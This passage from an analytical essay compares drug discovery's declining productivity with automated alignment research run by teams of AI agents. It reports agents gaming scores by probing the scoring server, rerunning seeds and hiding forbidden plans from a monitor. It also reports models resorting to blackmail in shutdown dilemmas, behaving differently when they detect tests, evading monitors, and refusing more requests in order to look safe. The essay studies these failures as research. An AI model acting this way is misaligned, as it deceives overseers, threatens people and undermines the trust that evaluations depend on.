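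Drugs per dollar can fall in this way without anyone wasting money. If an approved drug becomes more valuable, a sensible company will fund projects it would once have rejected as too unlikely to succeed. It will get fewer drugs per dollar but may still make a good profit. Cancer research could be a current example. High US prices have drawn in so much money that many companies are pursuing the same few targets, and Scannell suspects that the average company earns a poor return.

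Of the four causes, this is probably the hardest to test, because almost any increase in spending per drug can look like indiscipline afterwards. *Why clinical trials are broken and how to fix them* doubts that it mattered much.

### Screening and the timing of the decline

The remaining cause, misplaced faith in molecular biology and brute-force screening, comes closest to premise 3. Scannell told Decoding Bio that drug research is closer to a series of decisions than to manufacturing, although much of the literature on productivity makes it look like manufacturing. A faster production line makes more products, but faster research is of little use to a company that keeps making the wrong decisions.

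Yet people in the industry often knew that their tests were weak. In 2018, companies were testing about 1,500 cancer drugs in people based on cell and animal models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Specialists who knew a model's flaws had reason to keep quiet, since managers might cancel their programmes. Cancer researchers gave Scannell another explanation for the lack of investment in better models. Once a company publishes early trial results, competitors can see which target it chose and pursue it too, without having paid for the model that identified it. In such cases the researchers' judgment was sound, but their companies had little incentive to act on it.

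The timing fits premise 3 badly. Industrial screening can't have caused the decline, which began decades before companies adopted screening in the 1980s and 1990s, and the decline did not become noticeably steeper when they did. At a halving every nine years, drugs per dollar fell about 22-fold between 1950 and 1990, and a little under fivefold between 1990 and 2010. Scientists noticed the problem early. They asked in a 1980 *Nature* article what was slowing drug innovation, and speculated in another article two years later about an end to the search for new drugs.

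The timing is also a problem for the rival explanations. When Congress passed the 1962 amendment, productivity had already been falling for twelve years, and at the usual rate it would have dropped by a factor of 2.5. Health systems began to prefer generics only in the 1980s, although good drugs that were still under patent could already discourage competitors. Undisciplined spending fits the early decades better. The most likely explanation for such a long decline is several overlapping causes, but the smoothness of the curve is also somewhat suspect. Scannell calls such long-run data a "Frankenstein's monster" because researchers stitched them together from sources that changed over time.

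A broader version of the judgment reading fits the timing better. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers could quickly try a new compound in patients, which told them directly whether it helped. The OECD essay gives the gradual loss of such productive methods as one of two broad explanations for the decline. But doctors stopped using patients as experimental material mainly because it was wrong, not because laboratory work was cheap, so this loss of good evidence had little to do with execution outrunning judgment.

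### Success rates and cost per candidate

A simple identity separates the effect of poor selection from the effect of rising costs:

drugs per dollar = success rate / cost per candidate

The success rate is the share of candidates entering human trials that win approval. The cost per candidate is total research spending, including money spent on compounds that are never tested in people, divided by the number of candidates that enter trials.

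DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimated that companies spent an average of $1,395 million in 2013 dollars for each approved drug, including spending on compounds they abandoned. At a 10% success rate, that is about $140 million for each candidate that entered trials. If a dollar bought eighty times as many drugs in 1950, each drug then cost roughly $17 million in 2013 dollars. How much of the difference comes from selection depends on the success rate in 1950, which is uncertain. The table below uses several possible rates for 1950 and assumes a rate of 10% in 2010.

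| Success rate in 1950 | Rise in cost per candidate by 2010 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80-fold |
| 20% | 40-fold |
| 40% | 20-fold |
| 100% | 8-fold |

Even if every candidate had succeeded in 1950, the cost per candidate must have risen eightfold. The last row also overstates how much judgment could explain, because a failed candidate usually costs less than one that goes through every trial. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, attributes about 75% of development costs to failures. If companies had known in advance which candidates would fail, they could have saved that money and produced about four times as many drugs per dollar. Productivity in 2010 would still have been some twenty times lower than in 1950.

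Poor selection of drug candidates can also raise the cost of trials. If a screen yields drugs with half the benefit, a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it. Poor judgment may therefore explain some of the growth in trial costs, though it is hard to say how much.

A defender of premise 3 can answer that a flat success rate is itself a failure. If the new laboratory tools had worked as hoped, a candidate entering trials in 2010 should have had a much better chance of success than one entering in 1950. This reply accounts for the lack of improvement, but not for the rising costs.

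Selection may also have improved while a rising standard hid the improvement. In the earlier example, the company with the large screen tests 10,000 compounds for each one it selects. With a predictive validity of 0.4 and a pool where 1 in 100 compounds is good enough, about 21% of its picks are good enough. The company then improves its test's validity to 0.5, but older drugs and stricter regulators raise the standard until only about 1 in 275 compounds is good enough. Its success rate stays at about 21%, so the improvement doesn't show in that figure.

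### Did success rates stay flat?

The 2012 paper states that a small-molecule drug's chance of getting through clinical trials stayed roughly constant for fifty years. *Why clinical trials are broken and how to fix them* points out that the study cited for this compares only two six-year periods, 1993 to 1998 and 1999 to 2004. Other figures suggest stability over a somewhat longer period. GEN (2009), a trade magazine, reports a 2004 analysis in which the ten largest companies had an average success rate of 11%, close to the one in ten that recent reviews give.

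Several sources report that success rates fell instead. *Managing risks in drug discovery* states that clinical failure rates rose considerably within two decades. *The promises of quantitative systems pharmacology modelling for drug development* suggests that a growing number of terminated compounds was one reason for rising costs. The economist Massimo Riccaboni, who worked on a database of about 28,000 projects dating from the beginning of the 1990s, reports in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2012) that failure became more common at every stage, especially in Phases II and III.

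A later study of more than 50,000 projects makes the disagreement look smaller. In *The endless frontier*, Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020) found that failure rates in human trials were higher in 2000–2009 than in the 1990s, then fell in 2010–2013, but not to their 1990s level. Comparing only the 1990s with the 2000s would therefore show a clear deterioration, while comparing more distant years could show little change.

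Part of the apparent rise in failure may also be delay. Pammolli and colleagues count a project as having failed a phase if it doesn't reach the next one within four years, so a slow success can count as a failure, and Phase III trials became slower over the period.

None of these comparisons covers the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, when much of the decline happened. For the years they do cover, a halving of the success rate seems a reasonable upper estimate, which would account for a factor of two in the eightyfold decline.

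### The move into harder diseases

Companies also changed what they worked on, which could lower the success rate even if they selected candidates as well as before. Riccaboni's talk draws on *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (2011), a paper written with Fabio Pammolli and Laura Magazzini. They compared projects begun in 2000–2004 with those begun in the 1990s, and estimated that the later ones would yield 48% as many new drugs per year. Riccaboni attributes the fall to a dramatic change in the mix of projects, without which the success rate would have stayed constant.

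The mix of projects certainly moved towards riskier areas. Drugs for cancer and immune conditions rose from about 22% of projects in the 1990s to 30% in 2000–2007, and only 1.8% of projects in that group succeeded, counting from the preclinical stage. Heart and circulation drugs, with a success rate of 4.9%, fell from 11% of projects to 6%. Companies also took on more projects for chronic diseases and for life-threatening ones, and both kinds of project have lower success rates.

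Published success rates allow a rough check on how much the shift between disease areas mattered. Applying each area's average rate to the 1990s mix gives an overall success rate of 4.5%, and applying the same rates to the 2000–2007 mix gives 4.2%. The broad shift from heart disease to cancer would therefore have cut the expected number of drugs by only about 7%, far less than half. Riccaboni and colleagues used finer categories, which would show a larger effect because companies also moved towards harder diseases within each area.

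The comparison also depends heavily on assumptions about unfinished projects in the later group. A project begun in 2004 had at most seven years to reach the market before the 2011 paper appeared, but drugs launched after 2000 had taken an average of 13.9 years from patent to launch, up from 9.7 years in the 1990s.

The move into harder diseases does little to support premise 3, even though choosing what to work on is part of research judgment. It was a reasonable bet for the companies, because the average cancer drug had about twice the yearly sales of the average heart drug and patients had a greater need for it. Lower success in these areas reflects how difficult the problems were, and is little evidence of whether companies had become worse at choosing among candidates.

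Riccaboni also expected part of the slump to pass. A new technology such as genomics produces many promising targets at once, and companies need years to learn which of them are any good, a delay Riccaboni calls a "gestation lag". Unlike premise 3, this explanation implies that judgment will eventually catch up.

### What changed after 2010

The decline stopped at about the time the 2012 paper's data ended. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a follow-up paper discussed by Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) in *Journal Club*, found that the cost per drug had stabilised since 2010. Scannell told Decoding Bio that drugs per dollar have "bumped around flat" since then, with no sustained rise. Century of Bio writes that the decline has steadily continued, but that conflicts with Scannell's reading of the data. Even flat productivity is a large change from the old trend, under which a dollar in 2026 would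 buy about 29% as many new drugs as in 2010.

Yearly approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, to about 50. If drugs per dollar stayed flat, research spending must have roughly doubled too. Even so, the industry's recent returns on research were probably below its cost of capital, although the new weight-loss drugs may have raised them a little.

One reason for the change is better evidence about which targets matter. People who carry a rare variant of a gene show what happens when that gene works differently. According to Century of Bio, drug mechanisms with support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed. Scannell similarly explains that when a disease has a simple genetic cause, researchers can identify the right patients and build laboratory models that predict fairly well what will help them. Genetics has been much less useful for common diseases with many causes.

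This complicates the contrast between execution and judgment. After a long delay, cheap DNA sequencing gave companies a better way to choose drug targets, even though the usual account of Eroom's law cites sequencing as progress that didn't help. Cheap execution improved judgment in this case because it produced evidence about people instead of more scores from the same weak tests.

The pattern of improvement across diseases also gives some support to the judgment reading. Pammolli and colleagues found significant late-stage improvements in drugs for infections, blood disorders and heart disease, where it is often straightforward to measure whether a treatment is working. Phase III failure became more common for drugs acting on the nervous system, and no Alzheimer's project in their data got through Phase III in the years they compared. Cancer is a partial exception, since its early-stage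 failure rates fell even though its laboratory models have a poor reputation.

The share of projects on rare diseases grew from 3% in 1990 to about 16% in 2017. Rare diseases often have a known genetic cause, which makes selection easier, but companies working on them also face less competition from old drugs and often qualify for faster review, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from judgment. The shift toward rare diseases also makes productivity look better than it is, because a drug for a few thousand people counts as one approval, the same as a drug for millions.

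The FDA made approval quicker for some drugs. Companies can request a Breakthrough Therapy Designation for a drug with outstanding early results, and the agency granted 44% of such requests in 2016–2018, up from 33% in 2013–2015. Such a change can raise the number of drugs approved per dollar even if the candidates are no better.

Some companies also became stricter about which projects they continued. Across the industry, companies ended about 70% of projects begun in 2000–2009 within the year that preclinical research started, an increase of roughly 20% on the decade before. In the best-known reforms, AstraZeneca began in 2011 to judge every project on whether it had the right target, tissue, safety profile, patients and commercial prospects, and encouraged its scientists to look for reasons to stop. Morgan and colleagues at the company reported in 2018 that the share of its candidates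 completing Phase III successfully had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company started below the industry average, so it might have improved somewhat anyway. Still, an increase that large is hard to attribute to luck alone, and the company achieved it by changing how it made decisions.

### How much of the decline judgment can explain

An eighty-fold fall is a little more than six halvings. Weak judgment directly explains one of them if success rates halved and it was entirely to blame, and none if success rates stayed flat. If failures account for three-quarters of costs, as estimated, better selection could have recovered at most a factor of four by 2010, or two halvings. Weak judgment therefore explains at most about a third of the decline, and probably much less, unless poor candidates were also a major reason why trials grew. Most of the rest is a rise in the cost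 of bringing each candidate through testing, which old drugs, stricter standards and generous budgets explain better than screening does.

Premise 3 is more convincing as an explanation of why cheap laboratory work failed to offset these costs. The improvements in genetically supported drugs and at AstraZeneca suggest that companies could have chosen better, and that choosing better improved results. But preclinical research accounts for only a small share of spending, so the gains from cheap execution would have been limited in any case.

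Premise 3 should therefore be weakened to the claim that costs rose for other reasons and poor judgment helped prevent cheap execution from offsetting the increase. A forecast of falling returns in alignment research would need a similar source of rising costs, such as tests that grow more expensive, as clinical trials did, or a standard of success that keeps rising.

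## Do automated alignment researchers work like a screening campaign?

Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 show what happens when testing ideas becomes easy in alignment research. In both, teams of Claude agents tried many ways of training a model and kept those that scored best on a fixed measure, as in a drug screen. The agents also used each result to design the next method, which is closer to the older iterative chemistry than to screening. They raised their scores quickly, but how far the gains carried over to other tests depended heavily on how varied the measures were.

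### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for a future where people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples and makes many mistakes. A stronger model has to learn from those labels and end up better than the weak model.

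The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. With a teacher that is right 60% of the time, a ceiling of 80%, and a student that reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Both models were small, so a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for about 800 hours in total, which cost $18,000 in computing and model fees, or roughly $22 an hour.

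This comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this let the agents use the test data to choose among methods, so part of the 0.97 may be luck.

Some agents also gamed the score. On a set of maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others repeated a training run with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of this. Limiting submissions stopped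 these tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

The researchers then tested two of the best methods on the maths and coding data, changing only their settings. The top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. It relied on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

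A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, went worse. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, well below the best. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences, and in production those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only a forced choice between two options. One trial of one method is weak evidence, but it fits their broader observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they started with.

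### Ten known alignment failures

The system in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reduced a few alignment failures, including sycophancy and political bias, with little human help. The later experiment, from August, covered more of what safety training has to fix. Its agents worked on ten failures, including power seeking and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

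For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of the research literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same loop:

1. An agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before it had any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.
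4. The agent trained a small target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the score and the code for the others to use.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps gets 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If any benchmark score fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the rest.

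The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with sycophancy the lowest. For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, which measured the same failure in a different setting, such as a new dataset. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

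The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so Petri, an open-source auditing tool, provided a more independent test. In an audit, one AI model invents scenarios meant to provoke the bad behaviour, and a judge model grades the conversation. The chosen methods improved on the original models for almost every failure and conversation length.

The methods also had to preserve general ability, but the check for this could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and with five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop with every method is hard to attribute to chance.

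#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' best method, which Anthropic puts 20% ahead.

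The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so this compares a first draft with the best of roughly 150 attempts. The geometric mean is particularly hard on first drafts because a single benchmark that fails to improve is enough for a zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. An agent could see which benchmark had caused the problem and fix it in the next round. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and add that picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the agents' figure. The experiment is better evidence of how much repeated testing and revision helps than of who has better ideas.

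Human ideas also didn't help as starting points. Thirty teams that each began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. In some jailbreak teams, each of the five agents started from a different human idea. These teams explored more widely at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods as the agents settled on the same approach.

In April, by contrast, giving each agent a different vague direction had helped a lot. Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The August agents ran on a newer model and could read a literature survey, either of which might have made outside direction less necessary. In both experiments, people had already chosen the problem and the measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied a task where agents have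 to build the measure themselves, in the form of a new benchmark, and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas.

#### Cheating

Chen and colleagues also searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. They found it in 39, or 2.4%, and excluded them. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some did more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

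The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only what the monitor detected. *Aligning Autoresearch* notes that these agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might. It also reports that current research agents aren't good enough at finding hacks of this kind.

### How the agents' work compares with screening

| | High-throughput screening | The agents' experiments |
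|---|---|---|
| Candidates | A ready-made library | Methods the agents devise as they go |
| Number tested | Up to millions | About 150 per failure in August |
| Measure | Usually activity against one target | PGR in April, several benchmarks in August |
| Use of results | Researchers keep the hits and modify them later | Agents revise the method in the next round |
| Side effects | Mostly left to later tests | Checked every round in August, but loosely |
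| Flaws in the measure | Compounds exploit them by accident | Agents sometimes look for them |

The number of candidates is much closer to Domagk's few hundred dyes than to a modern compound library, so according to the decision model, the agents should still gain a good deal from testing more. But that model leaves out iteration, and the agents were trying to improve their candidates each round.

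It is hard to tell whether the agents learned. Chen and colleagues plot each team's best score so far, which rises steadily, but it would also rise if the agents learned nothing. Suppose a team drew 150 methods at random from a bell curve centred on zero improvement. After a quarter of the draws, its best score would on average be about 80% of its final best, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues report for their teams. Better evidence for learning is that later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones, which wouldn't happen with random draws.

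Wen and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison with screening while developing their system. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse than when they could develop ideas as they worked. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, and the agents wasted computing time on them instead of changing direction after early bad results. They also argue that agents have an advantage over programs that select and alter ideas by score alone. If a training run fails because of one bad setting, such a program may abandon the whole approach, while an agent can read the training logs, correct the setting and try again. These lessons come from preliminary runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

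The same kind of loop is spreading to other AI research. *Athanor* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses a model's weaknesses, runs training experiments and uses the results to refine its training recipe, for general abilities as well as alignment. Some alignment tasks do have a fixed library. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents search more than 131,000 features (patterns of activity inside a language model) for those that correspond to a particular concept. But the agents also have to write the prompts that reveal what a feature responds to, so they design the assay as well as run it.

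#### What the agents were free to change

The agents tended to stick to one type of method, much as a chemist who keeps improving one lead compound may never find a better one with a different structure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach they took from the literature. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. The resulting methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. In Petri audits, they were much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

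Chen and colleagues also restricted which methods the agents could use against sycophancy, while giving each team at least 150 attempts. One team could only train the model to imitate example answers, but could create any examples it liked. Its best method closed 4.5% of the gap, the lowest result, even though it proposed more methods than any other team. The best result rose to 18.7% when agents could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% when they could use any method.

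This resembles the rival explanation for the failed antibacterial screens, since more attempts could not make up for a poor set of options. But the restriction was artificial. Agents without it found the better techniques themselves, which a screen of a fixed library can't do. The study also covered only one failure and ran each version once.

#### Optimising several properties at once

Two larger runs in August show the value of measuring side effects from the start, as James Black's group did. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on a model with 72 billion. Both teams tried to improve ten safety scores at once, all from Petri audits. On a scale where 10 is worst, the average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Improving one kind of safety seldom made another much worse.

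The main trade-off was with helpfulness. The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests, so Chen and colleagues decided in advance to reject any version that refused harmless requests noticeably more often than the original. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best version that passed had an overall score of 21.6. The highest-scoring version got 48.0 but failed this check, as did every version scoring between the two. Without it, the agents' week of work would have led to an overcautious model. The researchers' choice of measure therefore changed the outcome more than extra attempts were likely to.

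### What the transfer results imply about predictive validity

Neither experiment measured how well its benchmarks predict a model's behaviour in real use, so the transfer results are only indirect evidence of predictive validity. If a method helps only on the benchmark agents used to select it, it probably won't help users.

Chen and colleagues tested this by giving a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model 11.9% worse by the same measure on the other.

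A larger version of the test had the same result. Three teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and scored 453 methods between them. An agent's best method typically closed 24% to 79% of the gap on its own team's benchmark, depending on the team. On refusal benchmarks the teams hadn't seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average, and a top score on one team's benchmark barely helped predict performance on these other tests. This is the strongest support in either experiment for the warning from drug discovery.

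Using several benchmarks worked much better, as the gains on hidden benchmarks and in Petri audits show. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a second test adds a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks with different sources, formats or scoring methods. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a single benchmark. It tested whether safety benchmarks for AI agents could replace one another when ranking models. The strongest adjusted correlation with an outside measure was 0.72, between two tests that both score compliance with harmful requests. With only 19 models, the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

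A new dataset doesn't guarantee that a test is independent. The April test data included examples that were harder or came from different sources, partly to catch methods that had only learned the quirks of the training data. On maths and coding, some of the agents' shortcuts still passed because the test data had the same quirks. Petri's audits share no scenarios with the August benchmarks, but Claude models conducted and judged the audits, and AI models also graded some of the benchmarks. Any mistakes the judges share would make the methods look better on both.

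#### Diminishing returns near the top

Even with several benchmarks, the highest scores may not have meant much. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. The table gives the methods' Petri scores, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
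| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came in the lower half of the score range. If scores followed a bell curve and predictive validity were the same throughout, moving from the median to the top should have helped about as much as moving from the bottom to the median. The benchmarks separated bad methods from decent ones but were little use for choosing among the decent ones. A team in that position gains little from testing more methods until it has a better measure.

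Chen and colleagues offer this as a question, because they audited only four methods for each failure. The small models may already have been about as safe as they could become, which is plausible for prompt injection, where 2.1 is close to the best possible score of 1. Or safety may have kept improving, but too slowly for the audits to detect.

#### More realistic tests cost more

Researchers can try hundreds of methods when each needs only half an hour of training and a set of short benchmarks. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that finding them will take many long runs. Progress on alignment could then fall behind progress on general abilities, where feedback is easier to get.

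The August experiments give a rough idea of how fast the computing time per candidate can rise. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, each of the twelve agents had eight GPUs, or about 47 GPU-hours for each version submitted. If each agent in the main experiments kept one GPU for the full 48 hours, those experiments used about 1.6 GPU-hours per version, so the figure rose roughly thirtyfold with the move to a larger model and broader audits. Increases of this kind drove Eroom's law, although computing power gets cheaper over time and clinical trials generally have not.

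Chen and colleagues also tried again to improve a production-grade model, and did better than in April. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

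However, the agent was optimising its score on that same Petri audit, so the 65% may overstate the improvement, as any score also used for selection can. The April trial on Sonnet 4, which found no clear benefit, used a separate evaluation. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

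## What does alignment research have in place of a clinical trial?

The methods that Anthropic's agents found did well on benchmarks and in audits. A drug candidate with equally good laboratory results would next go into people, where most fail. The test that counts most is the pivotal trial, usually in Phase III. It provides four things that tests in cells and animals can't:

- an outcome independent of the earlier tests, such as whether patients live longer;
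- an endpoint fixed in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards;
- subjects from the target population, meaning people who have the disease;
- failure at a bounded cost, because a harmful drug reaches at most some thousands of volunteers under medical supervision.

Scannell and colleagues add that companies decide beforehand what result will count as success and often keep doctors and patients from knowing who received the drug.

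Alignment researchers have five main substitutes for a clinical trial. They score models on benchmarks and run behavioural audits, as in Anthropic's experiments. They also plant flaws in models to see whether auditors can find them, inspect the activity inside a network, and monitor models that people already use. The ratings below are rough.

| | Independent outcome | Endpoint fixed in advance | Target population | Bounded cost |
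|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Only if kept out of training and selection | Yes | Often the right model, but in artificial situations | Yes |
| Behavioural audits | Only if kept out of training and selection | Loosely | Often the right model, but in artificial situations | Yes |
| Planted flaws | Yes, for the planted flaw | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inspection of internals | Partly | Rarely | Often the right model | Yes |
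| Monitoring in use | Yes, for visible harm | Rarely | Yes | Only if the harm is small or reversible |

### Why researchers have to use proxies

Alignment researchers rely on proxies because they can't safely give a possibly dangerous system a real chance to do harm. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with research on making models more capable, where researchers train a model, score it, adjust the training and try again. The score measures something close to what they want, so they soon see their mistakes. Alignment researchers have to infer from the proxies how a system would behave in other situations, and people make systematic errors in this kind of inference.

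Other sciences have progressed despite poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues credit such recoveries to iteration, and note that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. They fear iteration will fail in alignment, where researchers may discover an error only after deployment.

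The research programme they examine would also pass errors from one generation of agents to the next. Each generation would help produce the evidence that the next is safe, and the next would then take over more of the work. The errors needn't come from sabotage, since honest mistakes are enough. Some would be mistakes a human researcher is unlikely to make. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", letting the model under study know that it is being tested.

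The argument is weaker for failures that today's models show openly. Researchers can provoke such a failure, change the training and test again, and a mistake does limited damage. Anthropic's work on blackmail illustrates both this process and how a proxy can mislead the people using it.

### When the score improves but the behaviour doesn't

Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models by giving them a goal and a fictional dilemma. For example, a model might learn from emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The models sometimes responded with blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behaviour out.

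The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. Despite these gains on the test, training on cases like it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of situation.

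Training on another set of examples matched the best test result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so they look much less like the test. The model trained on them also did better on a separate audit. The researchers could not have used the main test to choose between the two kinds of training, because their scores on it were about the same.

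The difference also appeared in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on dilemmas that resemble the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

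The separate audits partly served the purpose of a trial here by exposing a remedy that worked only on the measure used to develop it. They could do so because the researchers had kept them out of the training. Once researchers choose methods by their audit scores, as Anthropic's agent did when working on an early version of Opus 4.8, the audit becomes one more test to optimise. Clinical outcomes don't lose their value as a test in the same way, because a company that selects drugs by how long patients live ends up with drugs that help patients live longer.

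Audits also lack a fixed endpoint. Anthropic, in a 2026 discussion of failures found by auditing, advises caution about how often each one seems to occur, because the search targeted interesting failures and the scenarios often include details tailored to particular models. A difference between two models may only mean that nobody found the right scenario for one of them. The freedom to follow leads makes audits good at discovering problems but poor at measuring whether a remedy worked, unless researchers set the scenarios and scoring before they test it.

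### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, whereas a tumour grows or shrinks regardless of whether the patient is in a trial. Auditors can therefore examine the exact model that a company plans to release and still get a misleading picture of how it will behave with users.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of audit transcripts, but probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, detected awareness of a test in 29%. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal pattern linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more, for instance by going along with harmful instructions. Some, but apparently not most, of its good behaviour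 in tests therefore depended on recognising them as tests.

Part of the problem is that the tests look artificial. In one experiment that Lermen cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83, which means that, given one of each, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, so they could tell the difference too. Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In another study that Lermen cites, reasoning models were more likely to produce unsafe answers when they thought they were being tested.

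Newer models haven't made this easier. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also that it remarked on being tested significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic says the more capable Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested, which it doesn't always put into words. When good behaviour and test awareness rise together, a company can't easily tell how much of the improvement would persist in ordinary use.

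OpenAI acknowledges the same limit in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this result alongside the findings on test awareness. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* considers Astra much better behaved than its predecessor for practical purposes, but argues that there is little reason for confidence about the more dangerous kinds of misalignment in a model so aware of tests and so good at evading monitors.

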